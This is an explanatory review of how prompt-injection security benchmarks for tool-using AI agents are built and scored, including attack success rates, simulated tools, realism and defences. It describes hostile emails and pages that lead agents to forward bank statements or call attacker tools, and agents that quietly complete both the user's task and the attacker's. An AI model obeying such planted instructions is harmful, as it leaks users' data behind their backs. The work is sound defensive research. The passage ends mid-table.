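# Simulated Tool Outputs in Agent Safety Benchmarks: Realism, Fixed Test Data and Measured Attack Success

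## How an agent security test works and what its attack rate means

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a mail client or a web browser, and reads what they return, repeating this until it finishes a task. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user, some of whom may be hostile. Security benchmarks for agents try to measure this danger. Their designers invent emails, web pages, files and messages, hide hostile instructions in some of them, and give the agent ordinary tasks that involve this material. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Researchers use it to compare defences, and AI companies now publish it when they release a model.

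Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. Without talking to the model, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will later read for a user, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead. Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on chat applications they built themselves. The search, email and memory tools in these applications returned content the researchers had prepared, and the model could not reach any real system. Later benchmarks kept much of this setup. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested models that read hostile text but did not act through tools. The first benchmarks for agents with tools were *InjecAgent*, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024),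 and *AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024).

Newer models are still more vulnerable to indirect attacks than to direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks typed into the chat but failed more often against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

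### The agent loop and the hostile email

Suppose an agent has access to its user's mailbox, and the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The model has not seen any mail yet, so it writes a tool call, which names a tool (here one that lists messages) and gives its parameters. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the tool output, in this case the text of twelve emails. That text goes into the model's context, the running record from which the model produces its next step. The model then either calls another tool or writes the summary. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in six steps, of which two are optional, a look-up in a store of documents and written reasoning.

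Eleven of the emails are harmless, and the twelfth comes from a stranger. It begins with a query about an unpaid bill, followed by an instruction for any assistant processing the mailbox to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The agent has a tool for sending mail. If it forwards the statement, the attack has succeeded, even if the agent also gives the user a faultless summary.

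Such a crude trick can work because the model processes everything in its context as one sequence. A conventional program has separate inputs for different kinds of data, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool outputs in a single context, separated only by textual markers. The model can therefore treat a sentence in an email as an instruction from the user.

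Users often want an agent to act on instructions in their mail, so a rule that it must ignore all of them would not settle which emails are attacks. Someone who asks an agent to answer the scheduling requests in an inbox, for example, has authorised it to act on what other people wrote. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and found that existing benchmarks and defences largely overlook them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) ran email scenarios under two user prompts, one that allowed only reading and one that allowed action. Its 8,400 emails came in two versions that shared the same professional body and differed in one clause, which asserted authority in one version. Two injection detectors from Meta could barely tell the versions apart, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Whether the twelfth email counts as an attack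 thus depends partly on what the user asked for, so a test has to fix both the email and the user's request.

### One test case from start to score

In a benchmark, the request for a summary is called the user task. The test data are the twelve emails and anything else in the mock account, perhaps a calendar and an address book. The payload is the hostile text, and the injection point is where the designers put it, here the body of the twelfth email. The attacker's goal is what the payload is meant to cause, in this case a bank statement reaching someone who should not have it.

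Designers also decide what the attacker can do when they choose an injection point. Anybody can send the user an email, but few outsiders can alter one from the user's employer. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that some earlier work overstated the threat by letting the attacker change the agent's surroundings at will, and it allows attacks only in places where a third party could realistically write. In *WASP*, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) give the example of an attacker who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page and could therefore collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. In their tests, which run on copies of GitLab and Reddit, the attacker may write a post or a comment but cannot change the page layout or edit what others have written.

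The designers then load the test data, payload included, into the mock account and give the agent the user task. The agent, which gets no warning, lists the messages, reads them and acts. Afterwards, a program inspects the final state of the account to check whether the outbox holds a message to the attacker's address with the statement attached. A separate check tests whether the summary is correct. Some benchmarks use a language model to judge the run from its record. The designers also run the user task without any payload, as a baseline.

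A single test case shows only whether one attack succeeded. To get a rate, designers commonly pair every user task with every attacker goal. Ten user tasks and four goals make forty cases with an attack, plus ten runs without one.

### Three fractions

Debenedetti and colleagues reported three numbers for each agent, and later work has largely kept them:

- Benign utility = user tasks that the agent completes without an attack ÷ all user tasks.
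- Utility under attack = attacked cases in which the agent completes the user task ÷ all attacked cases.
- ASR = attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked cases.

Here are the three fractions for four invented agents on the forty-case test:

| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, no defence | 8/10 = 80% | 28/40 = 70% | 16/40 = 40% |
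| Weak, no defence | 3/10 = 30% | 10/40 = 25% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Capable, halts when it suspects an attack | 7/10 = 70% | 2/40 = 5% | 1/40 = 2.5% |
| Does nothing | 0/10 = 0% | 0/40 = 0% | 0/40 = 0% |

An agent that never acts has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, because the numerator counts harmful actions. A crash, an exhausted budget or a button the agent cannot find has the same effect on the score as a refusal. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as command-line agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, 3.2%. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because a cost cap had cut the model's runs short. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of web agents, checked failed attacks by hand and found that, refusals aside, most came from timeouts, unresponsive pages and clicks on the wrong element.

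Benchmarks usually guard against this mistake by also measuring utility, but an idle agent can score above zero on utility too. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents without any attacker, checks whether the database ends up in the right state. When the agent should deny a refund, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reported a retail figure of 5 out of 115 tasks, or about 4%. Designers could easily run an idle agent and report its scores beside the others.

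*FocusAgent* (2025) describes a real defence like the halting agent in the third row, in which a second model looks for attacks and stops the whole task when it finds one. The second model detected attacks well, but the agent got little done under attack, and false alarms stopped some tasks when there was no attack. A low ASR can come with low utility even when a defence does not stop the task. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, let through none of 13,935 attacks, but utility under attack averaged 29.0% over fifteen models. Small models fail many tasks anyway, so the defence may not account for all of the shortfall.

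The weak agent may have followed the injected instruction as often as the capable one, and look four times as safe only because it failed to complete the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues measured the two stages separately. Depending on the model, agents began to follow the hostile instruction in 16 to 86% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 0 to 17%. The published version of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and this protection shrinks as agents become more competent.

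In the first row, utility under attack and ASR add up to 110%, so the agent did both jobs in at least four of the forty cases. This overlap also occurs in real tests. When Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5, it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and carried out injected instructions in 26.3%, so it did both in at least a fifth of the runs. A user who looked only at the finished work would have no reason to suspect anything. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack more strictly, counting a case only if the agent solves the user task without adversarial side effects. Under that definition, the two figures cannot add up to more than 100%, so a reader has to know which definition a paper uses.

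### What an attack rate is relative to

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model, inputs, payloads and scoring rule used to measure it. Changing any one of these alone can change the rate.

"Model" here has to include the software around it, because safeguards can change the attack rate. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes its headline figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. With the safeguards on, the rate for the same model was 0.5%.

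The attack rate depends just as much on the inputs and payloads. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment and a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt in a graphical one, both without safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 0% across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after fifteen attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. The inputs can differ even under the same benchmark name. AgentDojo had 629 attacked cases when it was released, while *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) counts 949.

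The scoring rule includes the number of tries the attacker gets. If a payload succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen. A table could list either figure as the attack success rate. If every case were equally vulnerable, the formula would predict about 38% within fifteen attempts, so some cases are probably much more vulnerable than others.

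The measured attack rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored their runs twice, once with a language-model judge that read the record and once with a program that checked for concrete traces such as a stolen file. The average attack rate over 19 models was 19.6% by the judge and 15.4% by the program. The two methods could also rank models differently. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower attack rate than the open model Gemma-3-27B by the judge (12.6% against 13.8%), but twice the rate by the program (19.6% against 9.8%).

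Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the point in general terms. Their main example is jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model into breaking its rules, but the reasoning carries over. An ASR is an estimate of an underlying probability, which they call α, and α has no meaning until someone has laid down what counts as success, which attacks are of interest and under what conditions the attacker works. Two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and if both measurements are sound. For a judge that makes mistakes, the expected result of a one-try test is

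expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it takes for successes. In one of their examples, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases for each. Its errors fall differently, however, and the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%.

### Four senses of realism

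Designers of these tests often claim that their inputs are realistic. "Realistic" can mean at least four things, which are easy to tell apart in the inbox example.

Realism of content depends on whether a real stranger would write this email to this user about this bill. Realism of form depends on whether the email's length, markup, quoted replies, headers and other metadata resemble those of real emails. An email with convincing content can still reach the agent as three tidy lines of plain text, which few real emails do.

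Simulated tools have realistic state when the agent's actions change what the tools later return. If the agent deletes a message, it should no longer appear in the inbox, and a forwarded statement should appear in the sent mail. The mock tools of Greshake and colleagues ignored any query unrelated to the prepared content, so they were weak in this respect, as one would expect of a first demonstration.

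Platform realism is how closely a test matches the system in which the deployed agent runs, including its permissions, credentials and sandboxes (sealed-off environments that contain any damage). A deployed mail agent may need the user's consent before it writes to a new address, and a test without that step doesn't measure how vulnerable that agent is. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, existing agent software in which the model works only through shell commands. They then replayed 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Part of that drop may be chance, since they replayed only cases that had worked once, but it is large enough to cast doubt on applying an attack success rate from one platform to another.

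A test can be realistic in some ways but not others. *WASP* uses web pages from the real GitLab and Reddit, which makes their content and form more realistic, but the platform is a closed copy. *INFUSE* runs real commands in sealed containers, so actions have real consequences inside them, but its designers wrote the tasks and the attacks.

The usefulness of a measured ASR depends partly on whether test inputs resemble, in each of these senses, what deployed agents read. It also depends on the effects of keeping those inputs fixed, which would remain even if every test email were a perfect copy of a real one. Debenedetti and colleagues remarked in 2024 that benchmarks in this field commonly come with a static set of attacks. Fixed test data let researchers test every model and defence on the same inputs. However, developers can fit a system to those inputs, knowingly or not, and fixed data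 leave out adaptive attacks, in which an attacker whose first email fails rewrites it and sends another.

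## Four ways of producing the tool outputs in a test

When an agent under test calls a tool to read the latest email, the test's designers can supply that email in four ways. They can write the tool's output in advance, write a small program that looks up the email in a mock inbox, have a second language model invent it during the test, or install real mail software and fill it with made-up messages. Their choice determines what the agent can do during the test and whether it would find the same email on a second run.

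### Replies written in advance

In InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has already called the right tool with the right parameters, for example to open a mailbox. They give the model a ready-made record of that call and the reply. For agents that reason in writing, the record includes a line of reasoning that leads up to the call. GPT-3.5 wrote this line once for each user request, so every such agent starts from the same reasoning rather than its own. The model makes its first decision only after the hostile text has arrived. If it then calls the attacker's tool, the attack has succeeded, unless the goal is to steal data, in which case the call completes only the first of two steps.

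The designers store a user request, a tool call and a template for the tool's reply. An email template would have fields for the sender, subject and body, with a placeholder in the body, which an outsider can write. Code only replaces the placeholder with the attacker's instruction, so the agent sees a well-formed email whose body contains only that instruction. Zhan and colleagues list this as a limitation of the benchmark, since a real attacker could surround the instruction with harmless text.

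From the 330 tools described in an earlier project, ToolEmu, the researchers picked by hand the 17 whose replies contain material an outsider could alter. GPT-4 wrote a user request and a reply template for each, and the researchers corrected templates that did not fit the request. For the attacker's instructions, they drew nine tools at random and had GPT-4 choose one that could do harm and write an instruction for it. About 30% of these instructions lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of bitcoin. An agent would have had to stop and ask for it, which the benchmark would have counted as a failed attack, so the researchers added the missing details by hand. The final set has 30 instructions that harm the user directly and 32 that steal data. Pairing each of these 62 instructions with each of the 17 user requests gives the benchmark's 1,054 cases.

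The test pairs every attacker instruction with every user request, so the results can show which of the two is more closely associated with an attack's success. Zhan and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. For direct harm, attack success had an association of 0.28 with the user request and 0.18 with the attacker's instruction. For data theft, the figures were 0.31 and 0.20. The user request was therefore the better predictor of whether an attack succeeded, at least across these 17 requests.

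This design fails when an agent tries something the designers did not prepare for. An agent cannot, for example, search for the sender before reading the email. Even the data thefts need a reply that was not written in advance, because the agent must fetch the data before sending them to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 generate the replies for the fetching step during the test.

The model also has few tools to choose from, since it gets descriptions of only the tools that its test case involves. With so few options, a call to the attacker's tool is weak evidence that the payload caused it. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), which used InjecAgent to test a defence, added two more tools to each case because a model could pick the attacker's tool without any instruction from the attacker.

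Another benchmark of this type, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), lets the agent make its own calls but returns almost no information. It has ten agents, including a system administrator and a financial analyst, with 50 tasks and 20 ordinary tools in total. In one example, the administrator agent calls a network monitor and receives a single sentence reporting that the monitoring succeeded, followed by the payload. The reply contains no traffic, addresses or alerts. A mail tool built on this pattern would report that it had read the latest email without showing the email, and would give the same reply whichever message the agent had asked for.

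Agent Security Bench can work like this because its scoring depends only on which tools the agent calls. The agent has completed its task if it has called all the required tools, and the attack has succeeded if it has called the attacker's. The designers assume the attacker has added the benchmark's 400 attack tools to the agent's toolkit, perhaps through a marketplace for third-party tools. Such a test covers many kinds of harm with little work, but it cannot show whether an agent would have found the bank statement, attached it and sent it to the right address. Some of the attack tools also have descriptions that openly mention stealth or tampering, which might make a cautious model less likely to call them.

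*AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), also uses synthetic tools, which let an agent carry out the steps of a crime without causing harm. In its 110 basic tasks, the user is the wrongdoer and asks outright for help with crimes such as fraud or harassment. A high score on *AgentHarm* is therefore weak evidence of how an agent treats a stranger's email.

### A program that keeps track of the mailbox

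Debenedetti and colleagues wrote AgentDojo partly in response to InjecAgent, which in their view left out the agent's planning. Their benchmark has four environments: an office workspace, a Slack-like chat service, a travel agency and an online bank. For the workspace, they store an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive as data that the tools can read and change. They wrote some of the contents, had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus generate the rest from a few examples, and checked all of the models' output.

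The tools are ordinary Python functions. When the agent requests the latest email, a function looks it up in the stored inbox and returns its sender, subject and body. Later calls reflect any changes the agent has made. The agent chooses which tools to call and in what order, and a task can take up to 18 calls.

This freedom means that an agent may never open the poisoned email, in which case the attack cannot work. AgentDojo therefore stores a correct sequence of tool calls with each user task. The inbox and the other data contain placeholders for payloads, and the attack code fills only those that the correct sequence would show the agent. An agent that does the task correctly will almost certainly read the payload.

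Programs also score each run by comparing the data before and after it and, where necessary, inspecting the agent's answer. The version that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which they combined within each environment to produce the 629 attacked cases.

An agent in AgentDojo can do only what somebody has programmed. Adding a new application means writing its tools, its data, its tasks and a check for every task, and Debenedetti and colleagues say this manual work makes the benchmark harder to expand. The 2024 version also gives the attacker no control over where a payload appears in a tool's output, which can affect the results. They found that payloads near the end of the output worked best, with average success rates of up to 70% against GPT-4o. A real attacker might exploit this by timing an email so that it lands in the right place in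 a list sorted by date.

### A language model in place of the tool

Ruan, Dong and colleagues avoided most of this programming in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), which introduced ToolEmu. They stored only a description of each tool's purpose, parameters and reply format, with no inbox. When the agent asks for the latest email, a language model called the emulator reads the description, the call and the record of the run so far, and writes an email that fits. To the agent, this can look much like a reply from a real mailbox.

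ToolEmu was designed to test agents for carelessness more than for hijacking. Its user requests omit important information, and it tests whether the agent detects the omission before doing damage. An adversarial version of the emulator is instructed to invent circumstances in which mistakes are likely. For example, if the agent looks up a contact called Anna, the emulator might return two people with that name. Another language model, the evaluator, then judges from the record of the run whether the agent took an unacceptable risk.

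Ruan and colleagues had people check the failures that ToolEmu identified, and the raters judged 68.8% of them to be valid failures that could happen in reality. ToolEmu is therefore useful for finding weaknesses to investigate, but almost a third of its reported failures were false alarms, which is too many for the raw failure rate to serve as an estimate of how often a deployed agent would go wrong.

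Hostile text makes emulation even riskier. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection might fool the emulator as well as the agent, and a particularly successful one might also hijack the evaluator. Once a payload has appeared in an email, the emulator reads it as part of the record before writing the next tool output. If the emulator then reports a transfer that the agent never requested, the test has measured the emulator's weakness. A Python function that looks up emails avoids this problem because it doesn't follow instructions in them.

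Emulation widens coverage because a new tool requires only a description and the emulator can answer any call, including unforeseen ones. ToolEmu's tools came from 36 toolkits, covering areas such as office work, finance and home devices. But the emulator's replies can vary between runs. In one run, the latest email may be from the user's landlord, and in another, from a bank. The agent's next call will then probably differ too, and because the emulator bases each reply on the history so far, the runs diverge further with each step. Always choosing the emulator's most probable wording would reduce this divergence for a single agent, but two different agents would still phrase their calls differently and so receive different mailbox contents.

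Consistency within a run isn't guaranteed either. The emulator gets the landlord's email only from the record, so if the agent lists the inbox twice, the emulator has to reproduce the first list from that record. AgentDojo's function reads the same data again.

Some of the variation between runs is useful. Suppose an attack always works if the surrounding emails are about money and never works otherwise, and that half of all plausible inboxes are about money. A benchmark with one stored inbox will report a success rate of either 0% or 100%, however many times it is run. An emulated test gives different results from run to run, but its average over many runs approaches 50%, which is closer to what users would experience. Researchers can make an emulated test repeatable by recording the emulator's replies and playing them back, but the recording covers only the calls that the first agent made.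 If another agent makes different calls, the recording has the same limitation as replies written in advance.

### Copies of real websites and applications

The remaining option is to run real software on the researchers' own machines. For email, this would mean a working mail server with invented accounts and messages. The software generates the tool outputs, so they include whatever clutter and error messages the real product would produce. Evtimov and colleagues took this approach in *WASP*, using copies of GitLab and Reddit.

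In a more recent example, staff at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested agents on office work, customer service and travel booking. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes local installations of GitLab and the blogging platform Ghost, alongside simpler mock servers for files and databases. The agents reached all of these through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers deliberately left irrelevant material in place, so a code repository contained its history and unrelated files as well as what the task required. Because they controlled the data, they could also set timestamps to match each scenario, which an outside service would not have allowed.

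Installing real software takes much more work than writing a template. The researchers had to fill it with believable content, return it to its starting state before each run, keep it off the internet, and disguise local addresses and file paths that might have revealed the test environment. Some services cannot be copied satisfactorily. For Slack, the institutes connected their agents to a real workspace, which made that part a live test.

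### How the designs compare

| Design | Same email on a second run? | Consistency between calls | Breadth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies written in advance | Yes | Only as far as the designers wrote it | Many tools, but few possible actions | Writing and checking the replies |
| Stateful program | Yes, if the version is the same | Enforced by the stored data | A few applications | Programming the tools, tasks and checks |
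| Emulated tools | Not in general | Depends on the emulator | Almost any tool that someone can describe | Model calls for every reply, and human checking |
| Self-hosted software | Yes, after a full reset | Enforced by the software | Applications that can run locally | Installation, content, resets and computing time |

Published figures give a rough idea of the time and money these tests take. Zhan and colleagues took about an hour on average to evaluate a model on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, or 3.4 seconds per case. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running AgentDojo's 629 cases with GPT-4o costs US$35, or less than six cents per case. In the institutes' test, the average time for one run ranged from 28 seconds to about 13 minutes, depending on the scenario, model and pipeline. The three tests used different models and hardware, so these figures do not isolate the effect of test design.

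A benchmark can also use several designs at once. InjecAgent uses a prewritten first tool output and emulates a later one. The institutes combined mock servers, local copies and a live workspace, and had a language model play the user.

### The same scenarios in two test environments

A stored test is easy to rerun, but it is harder to tell whether another team that built the same test from a shared description would get the same result. Baek and colleagues provide evidence on this, because the two institutes ran the same twelve scenarios through pipelines they had built independently.

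The agents received ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. One request was to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last one, but the notes also mentioned that the user's company was thinking of suing. The scenarios tested whether the agent would keep sensitive information from people who should not have it. Each scenario had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety.

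Each institute designed six of the twelve scenarios, and both ran every scenario ten times with each of three models, which the report calls A, B and C. They also shared the criteria and a fourth model that simulated the user and judged the runs. They used different software, tool servers and limits on the length of a run. Singapore used its own software, while Korea built on Inspect, an open framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the simulated user, whereas in Korea's version the agent had to call the user as a tool.

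The table gives the percentage of runs that met every criterion, with Singapore's pipeline first and Korea's second:

| Scenarios | Model | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 38.3 / 41.7 | 51.7 / 56.7 | 16.7 / 15.0 |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3 / 35.0 | 100 / 98.3 | 58.3 / 35.0 |
| Singapore's | C | 50.0 / 43.3 | 55.0 / 47.5 | 23.3 / 26.7 |
| Korea's | A | 71.4 / 70.0 | 46.4 / 40.0 | 21.4 / 20.0 |
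| Korea's | B | 74.5 / 66.7 | 60.0 / 52.9 | 36.4 / 31.7 |
| Korea's | C | 65.4 / 50.0 | 36.5 / 38.0 | 19.2 / 18.3 |

The two pipelines largely agree. On the strictest measure, in the last column, they rank the models in the same order for both sets of scenarios, and five of the six pairs of scores are within five percentage points of each other. Some weaknesses also appeared in both pipelines. In a scenario where a pushy customer demands confidential details about a supplier, Model B met all the safety criteria in both pipelines, while Models A and C met only between 43% and 58% of them.

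The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios. It completed 35 of 60 runs correctly and safely in Singapore's pipeline and 21 of 60 in Korea's. Its safety hardly changed, but its correctness ranking among the three models fell from first in Singapore's pipeline to last in Korea's. A buyer looking for the most capable agent would have chosen a different model depending on which institute's figures they read.

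Part of this gap comes from all-or-nothing scoring, in which one missed criterion fails the whole run. When each criterion was counted separately, Model B's correctness on these scenarios was 91.3% in one pipeline and 85.6% in the other, a difference of less than six points. The difference in perfect runs was 23 points. This scoring also magnifies the judge's errors, because a few wrong verdicts can noticeably change the number of perfect runs. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria they checked from Singapore's runs and 95.6% of those from Korea's.

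Safety scores also depended on how far the agents got. If an agent never sent the email, the judge marked the criterion about its contents as not applicable. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, the judge marked 2.5% of the safety criteria as not applicable in Singapore's pipeline and 19.1% in Korea's. The safety percentages leave these criteria out, so the two institutes scored the same model on somewhat different sets of situations. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that had hit its limit, while Korea had none to exclude, which may account for some of the difference.

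The simulated user was another source of variation. In one flight-booking run, the agent said it could not find the reservation, and the simulated user replied with an invented confirmation number, flight times and price. The agent then continued as if the booking existed. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user slipped out of its role and offered to help the agent, mostly when the agent was Model B, though this did not seem to affect the scores. The researchers reduced such lapses by giving the simulated user more background about the scenario. An emulated mailbox can produce the same kind of error, because it also has to supply facts that nobody wrote down.

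Baek and colleagues treated the differences between the pipelines as part of the design and did not vary them one at a time. Their figures therefore cannot show whether Model B lost its lead because of the tool servers, the simulated user or the run limits. The same uncertainty would apply to an attack success rate.

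## How test emails, pages and messages differ from what deployed agents read

A real mailbox is full of HTML newsletters, quoted replies, signatures and requests to confirm an address or log in to see an invoice. Test emails tend to be shorter and plainer, and often contain no instructions except the attacker's. Some of these differences could raise the attack success rate and others could lower it, so a more realistic test could find either more or fewer successful attacks.

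Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to be more lifelike than AgentDojo. Its 60 handwritten tasks cover online shopping, GitHub projects and daily chores. Combined with 28 attacker goals, they make 560 attacked cases. The tasks average 7.1 steps and 3.17 applications, compared with 3.49 steps and 1.38 applications in AgentDojo.

### Length, clutter and markup

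Extra text around a payload can help or hinder the attacker. The agent might overlook one hostile sentence in a long page, but a filter might miss it too. In a longer task the agent reads more third-party text, but a weak agent may fail before it carries out either the user's or the attacker's instructions. When Li and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no defence in place, it completed all the tasks that took two steps and only 23.6% of those that took more than ten. The attack success rate was highest for tasks of around six steps, which is well above the average task length in AgentDojo. Longer tasks differ from short ones in content, so length may not explain the whole pattern.

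A personal website in AgentDojo is a line or two of plain text followed by the payload, while AgentDyn's pages are HTML with headings, links and advertisements. Li and colleagues did not test the same page in both formats, so their results do not isolate the effect of HTML on the attack success rate.

There is more direct evidence about injection detectors, the classifiers that some developers use to screen text before an agent reads it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, took 333 harmless texts and 333 attacks and altered each in three ways. They wrapped the text in JSON, a data format that many tools return, diluted it with other text, or put an official-looking prefix in front of it. The harmless texts came from a larger set about security and AI, chosen because such texts share vocabulary with attacks. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each detector wrongly flagged:

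| Detector | Larger set, unaltered | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Three detectors trained by Shire and Kim | 38–47 | 78–81 |
| ProtectAI | 22 | 45 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80 | 100 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 15 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 18 | 22 |

False alarms increased for every detector. However, these rates combine the three alterations, and the official-looking prefix may have made some harmless texts look like real attacks. The rates also do not apply to ordinary newsletters. The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained raised false alarms on only 1% to 5% of everyday harmless texts.

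False alarms can lower the ASR, because a payload in a blocked tool output never reaches the agent. They also interrupt the user's work, and the risk of interruption grows with the length of the task. If a task involves seven tool outputs and a detector makes independent errors on each, about 70% of runs would avoid interruption at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only about 1.5% would at 45%. In AgentDyn, the ProtectAI detector reduced GPT-4o's benign utility from 53.3% to zero and its ASR from 37.8% to 0.9%.

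Detectors can also miss attacks in unfamiliar content. One detector that Shire and Kim trained, based on the small language model DistilBERT, caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming vocabulary. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies caught 91.6% of the programming attacks. A developer who tested the DistilBERT detector only on general prose could badly overestimate how well it would protect a coding agent.

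### Who wrote the text and where it appears

People judge an email partly by its sender, and a model can do the same if the test includes enough information about the sender. GitHub's real address for automatic notices probably appears many times in a model's training data, but the model has no information about an invented company. AgentDojo uses fictitious senders and organisations throughout, while Li and colleagues kept some real ones. Realistic sender data could lower the ASR by making the model less likely to follow instructions from unfamiliar senders, or raise it if the attacker imitates a trusted sender. Li and colleagues did not vary the sender data separately, so they could not measure either effect.

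They also object to where AgentDojo puts some payloads. On the website of a fictional woman called Dora, the payload is part of the main text, which only Dora should be able to write, so an agent that follows it could reasonably believe it is following Dora's wishes. In AgentDyn's web pages, the payload can appear only in an advertising slot, which an outsider could buy. This more fairly tests whether an agent can use a page's layout to judge who wrote what.

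The same attack text can produce different results depending on where it is placed. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four environments in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They put an identical payload either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding which tools to use, and kept the task, the other tools and the scoring rule the same.

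Gemini 3 Flash had an attack success rate of 8.8% with the payload in tool outputs and 74.6% with it in tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% for outputs and 6.8% for descriptions. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the payload moved. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank for one placement was almost useless for predicting its rank for the other. In the banking and office environments, more than half of the pairs changed order.

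The effect on absolute risk was smaller for most models. Sakib and colleagues calculated how far a test of tool outputs alone would understate each model's ASR on its weaker surface. The average was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the total. A model's weaker surface was fairly consistent across environments. In 76.9% of cases, the surface on which a model did worse in three environments was also its weaker one in the fourth.

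The effect of defences also depended on where the attack was placed. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences on the banking tasks with three models. Repeating the user's request after each tool output reduced the ASR for attacks in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the ASR for attacks in tool descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tools it classed as unnecessary stopped every attack in both places, but reduced benign utility from 64.6% to 27.1%.

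The study covers two surfaces and mainly one style of payload, so it cannot show how much rankings would change between, say, an email body and a calendar entry. How much each surface matters for a particular agent also depends on who can write to it. Tool descriptions matter much more to someone who installs tools from strangers than to someone who uses only the mail client's own tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a payload's position within a single tool output can also matter.

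### Harmless instructions from other people

Real services often tell their users what to do. A bank asks for a code that it has just emailed, and a shop asks customers to log in before they pay. Such requests are rare in most security benchmarks, so a defence can ignore every instruction in a tool output and still complete almost as many tasks. In deployment, the same defence would prevent an agent from doing many ordinary jobs.

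In every AgentDyn task, Li and colleagues include at least one legitimate instruction that the agent encounters while working and must follow to finish. Every task also requires the agent to change its plan after reading something. They count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. A typical AgentDojo request is to pay a bill stored in a named file, and an agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it starts.

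They tested ten defences, several of which had combined a very low ASR with high utility on AgentDojo. The table shows the results on AgentDyn in percent. All rows use GPT-4o except Meta-SecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

| Defence | How it works | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool output | 63.3 | 56.1 | 31.2 |
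| Spotlighting | Marks tool outputs as untrusted | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
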